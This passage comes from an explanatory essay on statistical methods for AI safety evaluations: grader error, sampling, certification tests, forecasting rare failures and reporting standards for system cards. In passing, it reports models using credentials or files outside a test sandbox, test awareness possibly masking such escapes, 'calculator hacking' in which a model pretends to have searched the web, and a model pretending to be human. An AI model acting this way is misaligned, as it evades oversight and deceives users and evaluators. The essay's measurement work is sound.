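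To estimate how many harmful responses the grader misses, people also have to read some of the responses it did not flag. A simple random sample of these would consist mostly of refusals, so evaluators should sample more heavily where misses are likely, such as among responses the grader almost flagged, partial answers, and responses on subjects it has graded badly before.

Suppose 618 of the unflagged responses fall into such a doubtful group and the other 9,000 are plain refusals. People read a random half of the doubtful group and one in 20 of the refusals:

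| Group | Responses | People read | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 382 | 382 | 85 | 1 | 85 |
| Unflagged, doubtful | 618 | 309 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Unflagged, plain refusals | 9,000 | 450 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The evaluators weight each violation by the number of responses it represents and estimate 97 violations, or 0.97%. Without the weights, they would report 91 violations in the 1,141 responses that people read, or 8%.

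If the 15 real misses consist of 12 in the doubtful group and 3 among the refusals, this plan estimates their number with a standard error of about 8. Spreading the same 759 readings evenly over all unflagged responses would give a standard error of about 13. However, finding no violations in 450 refusals is compatible with as many as 58 in all 9,000, which would lift the overall rate above 1.5%. An evaluator who has to prove a low upper limit, and not just produce a good estimate, therefore needs to read many refusals.

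### A test for certifying a model

Evaluators can use a small set of human labels to set a pass mark for the grader's flagged rate, instead of having people check the flags. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops a hypothesis test of this kind. The test assumes that the model is unsafe, meaning that its violation rate is at or above a threshold *t*. The developer may certify the model only if the flagged rate would be improbably low for such a model. The main risk to control is certifying an unsafe model, a Type I error. Rejecting a safe model is a Type II error, and a more powerful test makes fewer of these.

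The test assumes that responses are independent, that each one either passes or fails, and that the human labels are correct. It also assumes that the grader is more likely to flag a violation than an acceptable response, and that its error rates are the same in the human-labelled set and the large graded set.

The evaluators first estimate sensitivity and specificity from the human labels. They then calculate the flagged rate they would expect from a model exactly at the threshold:

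*t′* = (1 − specificity) + J × *t*

They certify the model if its flagged rate is below

*t′* − 1.645 × √( *t′*(1 − *t′*)/*n* + *t*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*v* + (1 − *t*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*a* )

where *n* is the number of graded responses, and *v* and *a* are the numbers of violations and acceptable responses that people labelled. The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of a Type I error. The first term under the root covers chance in the flagged rate, and the other two cover chance in the estimated sensitivity and specificity.

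Suppose the developer in the running example wants to certify that the new model's violation rate is below 10%, using a sensitivity of 0.85 measured on 100 violations and a specificity of 0.97 measured on 200 acceptable responses. A model at the threshold would have 11.2% of its responses flagged. Subtracting a 3.2-point margin for chance gives a pass mark of 8.0%, or at most 31 flags in 400 responses. The new model has 32 and fails. If the evaluators had known the grader's error rates exactly, the pass mark would have been 34 flags and the model would have passed. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "oracle gap". Running the grader on more responses can't eliminate this gap, because the last two terms under the root depend only on the human labels.

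### How good the guarantee is

The theorem that Feng and colleagues call a finite-sample guarantee on Type I errors is weaker than the term suggests. It limits the risk of such an error to 5% plus a remainder that shrinks with the square roots of the three sample sizes, but it doesn't quantify the remainder. With ten labelled violations, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.85 has a 20% chance of catching them all. Its estimated sensitivity would then be 100%, and the formula would set the pass mark too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for very small calibration sets and for rare failures, and suggest exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) limits in those cases.

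The guarantee held in their experiments. They simulated 100 human labels and 10,000 graded responses with a threshold of 25%, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The risk of certifying an unsafe model stayed below 5%, even with graders that wrongly flagged half or more of the acceptable responses. The guarantee also held on two collections of offensive comments, where the test certified small toxicity classifiers, and on SafeRLHF, where it certified the responses of Alpaca-7B.

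Any single test can still give the wrong result. In one example, a classifier had a true error rate of 41%, above the 30% threshold, and the evaluators had only 25 human labels. By chance, the grader marked 9 of the 17 correct answers in that set as wrong. This raised the pass mark so much that the test wrongly certified the classifier. With a different 25 labels, people found only three errors, so a test based on human labels alone wrongly certified the classifier, but the grader-based test did not.

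The loss of power is the more serious limitation. In large samples, the grader-based test is more powerful than the human labels alone only if

J² > [ *t*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*x* + (1 − *t*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/(1 − *x*) ] / [ *x*(1 − *x*) ]

where *x* is the model's true violation rate. For the grader in the example, J² is 0.67:

| Threshold | True violation rate | Right-hand side | More powerful test |
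|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 0.57 | With the grader |
| 10% | 6.1% | 0.80 | Human labels alone |
| 1% | 0.5% | 6.3 | Human labels alone, by far |

At a threshold of 1%, the automated grader would flag 3.8% of responses from a model exactly at the threshold and 3.0% from a model that never broke the rule. To tell the two apart with 80% power, evaluators would need about 2,600 human-labelled acceptable responses, even with unlimited automated grading. People could instead show that the second model's rate was below 1% by reading 299 of its responses and finding no violations. The test therefore suits moderate thresholds and good graders. None of the simulations used a threshold low enough to count as a rare-failure test.

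In the experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference usually had more power than Feng and colleagues' test, but both had less power than the test with known error rates. Feng and colleagues prefer their own test because it gives information about the grader, which helps evaluators choose one. They add that evaluators must use separate labels to make that choice.

### From a small test to a large deployment

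An upper limit of 0.75% on the violation rate allows up to 7,500 violations per million requests. To show by testing alone that the chance of any violation in *N* requests is below 5%, an evaluator would need about 58 × *N* test requests without a violation. Nobody can run that many tests for a model that handles billions of requests, so any claim at that scale requires extrapolation.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the bad behaviour. This gives more information about each query than an ordinary test, in which a query that fails once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly look as safe as one that fails once in a billion. Most of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

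The method extrapolates how the highest probability of failure grows with the number of queries. It converts each query's probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. The natural logarithm of *p* then goes from −13.8 to −9.2, a third closer to zero. If it keeps moving a third closer to zero with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

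To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Some forecasts missed by so much that the average error was still a factor of about 50.

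They also forecast the chance of at least one bad response when each of *n* queries gets one response:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*)

The probability of at least one failure during a deployment can be high even when the probability of failure on each query is low. Forecasts based on 1,000 queries for deployments of up to 500,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate directly from the model without a grader. In a smaller and more realistic check with Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers sampled responses and searched for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would fail more than half the time. An ordinary grader's errors would spoil the method. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of harmless responses, a query that fails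 once in 10,000 attempts would seem to fail about 3% of the time.

The forecasts also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the test is large enough to reach the range where the straight line holds. Attackers who adapt to the model's replies break the first assumption. The checks covered at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast for billions of queries assumes the line continues well beyond the data.

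### Checking forecasts against real use

Developers can partly address the distribution problem by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next response. The same grader counted misbehaviour in these responses and, after the release, in real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming.

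For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the software after the release. Over three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories that OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests.

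The simulation did not beat the simplest forecast, that each rate would stay as it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would do better, but the data did not support this (*p* = 0.66). Many rates had hardly changed, which favours the simple forecast. The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software. With identical software, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

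Measuring rates this low requires an extremely specific grader. If a grader flags 35.2 responses per 100,000, it can wrongly flag at most about that many acceptable ones, so its specificity must be at least 99.96%. Even with that specificity, most of its flags could be wrong. Agreement between forecast and outcome doesn't rule this out, because the same grader produced both figures.

Simulation on real conversations will still probably miss failures that are too rare for the sample. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then weighting the results to correct for the skewed selection, as evaluators can also do for unflagged responses. That wouldn't help with failures that depend on abilities the old model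 lacked, since its users had no reason to make requests that required those abilities.

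## Reporting a result and judging a published one

Readers can check a safety score only if the evaluators publish how they produced it. For the invented fall from 12% to 8%, a minimum report has eight entries:

| Entry | What the developer would write | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Flagged rate on requests like these, three quarters about fraud and one quarter about weapons, with one attempt each | Other weights or more attempts give a different rate |
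| Prompts | 400 separately written, unpublished requests; a search of the new model's training data found no copies | Shared templates widen the interval, and exposure can lower the score |
| Scaffold and budget | System prompt, no tools, output limit, safeguards off | The score describes this configuration |
| Versions | Identifiers and dates for both models, the grader and its instructions | A provider can update a model under the same name |
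| Runs | One response per request from each model | Readers can tell an average from a best attempt |
| Grader error | Sensitivity 85% (100 labelled violations), specificity 97% (200 labelled acceptable responses) | Grader errors can create or hide a difference |
| Result and interval | 30 requests flagged for the old model only, 14 for the new one only; fall of 4.0 points, 95% interval 0.8 to 7.2 | The interval covers the choice of requests and responses, but not the grader's errors |
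| Comparisons | One planned comparison; five checkpoints tried on other prompts; results by subject are exploratory | Readers can allow for selection |

The developer should also report the fall corrected for grader errors, which is 4.9 points with an interval of about 0.9 to 8.8, and state that the correction assumes the same error rates for both models. Publishing Youden's J for each model, as Fiedler recommends, helps readers judge that assumption. Reporting the counts of 30 and 14 takes one line and lets readers calculate the paired interval.

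Outside evaluators should also disclose the terms they worked under. METR (2026) did this for Claude Opus 5.5. It tested the model on five tasks under an unpaid agreement, with API access for 10 business days. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR also states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

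### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra both compare a new model with its predecessors. The table shows which entries accompany four of their results. A dash means the passage on that result doesn't contain the entry. The entry may be in an appendix or a cited paper, so a dash is not evidence that the company skipped the step. The Opus column covers only the card's executive summary, which is too short to include most of these details.

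| Entry | Astra: hidden instructions (Gray Swan test) | Astra: realistic office work | Astra: HealthBench Professional | Opus 5.5: single harmful requests (summary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over behaviours | Share of misaligned outcomes on deliberately difficult tasks | Score adjusted for response length | Harmless response rate |
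| Prompt source | Contests in early 2026 | Simulated workplace applications | Public benchmark | – |
| Exposure | – | – | – | – |
| Scaffold and budget | Astra with safeguards; nothing on the older model's | With and without a policy on asking for confirmation | – | – |
| Number of items | 1,810 attacks | – | – | – |
| Grader error | – | – | Known advantage for long answers, with the adjustment | – |
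| Interval | – | – | – | – |
| Compared with | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models | Opus 5 |

Longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grader's rubric, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score drops from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI also publishes the raw scores and lengths, which lets readers see when the adjustment changes which model scores higher. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 leads Astra 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment and trails 56.5 to 58.3 after it.

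OpenAI reports 95% intervals for its test with a fixed set of jailbreaks. The test also partly addresses whether the model had trained on similar prompts, because half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A real decline is still possible where the same card describes a worse result on hateful images as not statistically significant, and where Anthropic describes Opus 5.5's slightly lower results on elections as within the margin of error.

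The grader's errors are the hardest entry to fill in, and they can matter even when a result makes the company look bad. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 on realistic traffic found more cases of the model pretending to be human and giving overconfident answers. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI thought the grader might be raising more false alarms on the new model than on the old one, and planned to investigate. He argues that a company without time to investigate should assume the worst. Collecting a few hundred human labels for each model would be better than assuming either explanation.

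A NIST evaluation is a good example of how to specify the estimand, although it measured reasoning and knowledge instead of safety. NIST gave separate intervals for performance on the fixed set of questions and on the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the population.

### Prompts chosen because older models failed

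OpenAI's main benchmark of harmful conversations and its fixed jailbreaks both target the failures of earlier models. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it biases comparisons in favor of newer models.

The invented example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose the evaluators keep only the 48 requests that the grader flagged in one run of the old model. Based on that model's five runs, the grader would flag about 35 of them (73%) again in a new run. Suppose a different model has the same 12% flagged rate on all 400 requests, and its labels have a correlation of 0.40 with the old model's. The grader would flag only 47% of the 48 requests for this model, so it would look 26 points safer on the selected requests even though it is no safer overall.

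OpenAI warns that, for this reason, the older models should be expected to have lower refusal rates on the fixed jailbreaks. The size of the bias depends on which models' failures were used to select the prompts and how similar those models are to Astra. Evaluators can avoid it by adding prompts chosen without looking at any model's responses. OpenAI has some evidence of this kind from simulating Astra on its employees' ordinary coding tasks, where Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Selection is a less likely explanation for that result, though it concerns a different kind of behaviour.

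### How far published numbers go

Anthropic tested several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Most scenarios could only be solved by escaping it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1.

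With 1,800 independent scenarios, the fall from 21% to 3.1% has a 95% interval of about 15.9 to 19.9 points, even without pairing. If shared templates reduced the scenarios' information to that of 180 independent ones, the interval would be 11.4 to 24.4 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the fall. But the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 has an interval of −0.9 to 1.3 points, so these results don't show which is safer.

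The news report doesn't describe how Anthropic detected the escapes, so readers can't correct for missed ones. They can still calculate that if Mythos 5.2 had really escaped in 21% of scenarios, the method would have caught only 15% of its escapes, which seems unlikely for something as concrete as opening a file.

Recognition of the test is harder to rule out as an explanation for the fall. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models before it, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Recognition would explain the whole fall only if it prevented about 85% of the escapes that would otherwise have happened. That is possible when most of the tasks have no legitimate solution, which is a clue that they are tests. The published figures can't show how much of the fall would carry over to real work.

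A reader can sometimes infer part of what a report leaves out. OpenAI's passage on office work doesn't give the number of tasks. Under the default confirmation policy, Sol had a misaligned outcome in 8.0% of cases and Astra in 3.0%. One of Sol's category rates is 0.2%. If that is a simple share of trials, there must have been about 400 or more, because a single failure in fewer trials would round to at least 0.3%. With 400 independent trials per model, the 5-point difference would have an interval of 1.9 to 8.1 points. If the trials were ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, the interval could include zero.

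The same results show why a report should describe the setup and the mix of tasks. Without the confirmation policy, the rates were 18.8% and 3.4%, an improvement of 15.4 points instead of 5. Sol's rate for unauthorised transactions was 38.0%, about twice its overall rate, so the category rates must use only some of the tasks. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of categories, which the passage doesn't give.

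Readers can also test what an interval includes. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from 2025, gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.45% ± 0.46% with standard thinking and 99.06% ± 0.36% with extended thinking. The overall figure is 98.76% ± 0.29%, and

½ × √(0.46² + 0.36²) = 0.29

This formula is correct if the errors in the two results are independent. If both modes answered the same prompts, some prompts were probably hard for both, and the correct margin lies between 0.29 and 0.41. The ± margins fit about 2,770 responses per mode if they are 95% intervals, but only about 720 if they are standard errors.

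### When the grader or the prompts change

Evaluators have good reasons to change a test, such as errors in the grader, revised rules or a need for harder prompts. But readers can then mistake the effect of the new test for a change in the model. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare its results with scores from earlier cards.

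Suppose the developer in the invented example replaced its grader between the two releases. The old grader flagged 12% of the old model's responses, and the new grader flagged 8% of the new model's. The remedy is to give the old responses to the new grader as well. If it flags 9% of them, three of the four points came from the change of grader:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's responses | 12% | 9% |
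| New model's responses | 11% | 8% |

Rescoring 400 saved responses takes 400 grading calls and doesn't require access to the old model. Running the old grader on the new responses fills in the fourth cell and shows whether the improvement is the same under both graders. Here the flagged rate falls by one point under each. If the falls differed, the evaluators would need human labels for responses from both models to decide between them. They would also need human labels to show that the new grader is more accurate, since a lower flagged rate could just mean that it misses more of the responses it should flag.

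If something goes wrong while a model is being tested, such as an answer leaking, rescoring its response can't show how it would have done otherwise. After publishing Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic applied an improved detection pipeline to the old answers, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For 11 problems affected by leaked answers, Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran the problems, and the model still got 8 right.

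When the prompts change, the old model also has to be run again on the new ones. Anthropic added policy areas and replaced a small share of its prompts before testing Opus 4.1, and published results for Opus 4 beside the new ones. Changes to the categories can matter just as much. *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a new category for illegal drugs, one category split in two and two others merged. It gives an overall harmless rate of 97.84%, 1.4 percentage points below the rate for Opus 4.6.

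A new category could cause a fall of that size if the older model's score didn't include it. For example, if a model scored 99.2% in each of 14 equally weighted categories and 80% in a new fifteenth, its average would drop to 97.9%. Testing both models on the new set removes this problem. If the old model is no longer available, the evaluators can at least compare the two models on the prompts that stayed the same.

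"The old model" can also mean either the version released at launch or a later update. OpenAI's comparison figures may come from later versions of the earlier models, which suits someone choosing between today's products. Measuring whether safety improved from launch to launch requires responses from the launch version, so evaluators should save them.

A series of tests can change quickly. On September 22, less than three weeks after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI noted that it had revised some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, includes a new test called Blocker Deception. OpenAI also dropped two tests of hidden instructions because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Such tests no longer help to rank good models, but they can still detect when a new model is worse than earlier ones.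 A small fixed set is therefore worth keeping.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST asks evaluators to state the estimand, choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. It presents its regression models as a promising option, not a requirement. An evaluator who follows this advice could fill in the entries for the estimand and the interval, but NIST's summary contains no procedure for checking a grader against human labels.

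The guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds one setup detail to report, whether the model's safeguards were on. An evaluator could follow both documents and still publish a flagged rate without the grader's sensitivity and specificity, so the minimum report must also include them.

Common benchmarks still fall short even in reporting an interval. Messing compared six of them and found that three (AILuminate, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena) accounted for uncertainty from the choice of items. None of the six measured how much the score varied with the wording of the prompts or the temperature.

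### The case against longer reports

Automated grading is cheap, so cost is a weak objection, though it is the most common one. Messing made 50,760 grading calls for about $12 in his safety experiment. He estimates that using three graders and three wordings of their instructions, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. For his 141 responses, that is 1,269 calls, or about 30 cents at the same average price. Adding more wordings and eight repeats of every call would multiply the original cost by 120 and reduce the error by only another 3%.

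Human labeling takes a lot of time. Two experts who each spend five minutes per response need a combined 50 hours to label 300 responses, and the transcript of a long agent task can take far more than five minutes to read. A developer with dozens of tests can't do this for all of them before every release, but it can validate the few results it will use to decide whether to release the model and mark the others as unvalidated.

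Evaluators can fill in most of a detailed report's entries without revealing private prompts. They can publish the labels under item numbers, so that anyone can calculate paired differences, and show a few retired prompts as examples. Details of the grader are more sensitive, because a developer who knows them can train a model to satisfy that grader. Using several graders limits the gain. In Messing's simulation of a test scored from 1 to 5, a developer who tried ten variants and published the best one gained 0.26 points. Using three graders reduced this gain by 30%, and adding five wordings brought the total reduction to 46%.

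Companies also want to release models quickly, and a full report takes time, but some of it can come after release. OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3 and updated it on three later dates that month. The change log included a correction to Astra's HealthBench scores. But a correction after release can't influence the decision to release, so companies have to check the results behind that decision before they make it.

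The eight entries fit in one table row per result, and a data file can hold the individual labels. A compact format matters because system cards are already long (the one for Mythos Preview has at least 244 pages), and more text would make the important figures harder to find.
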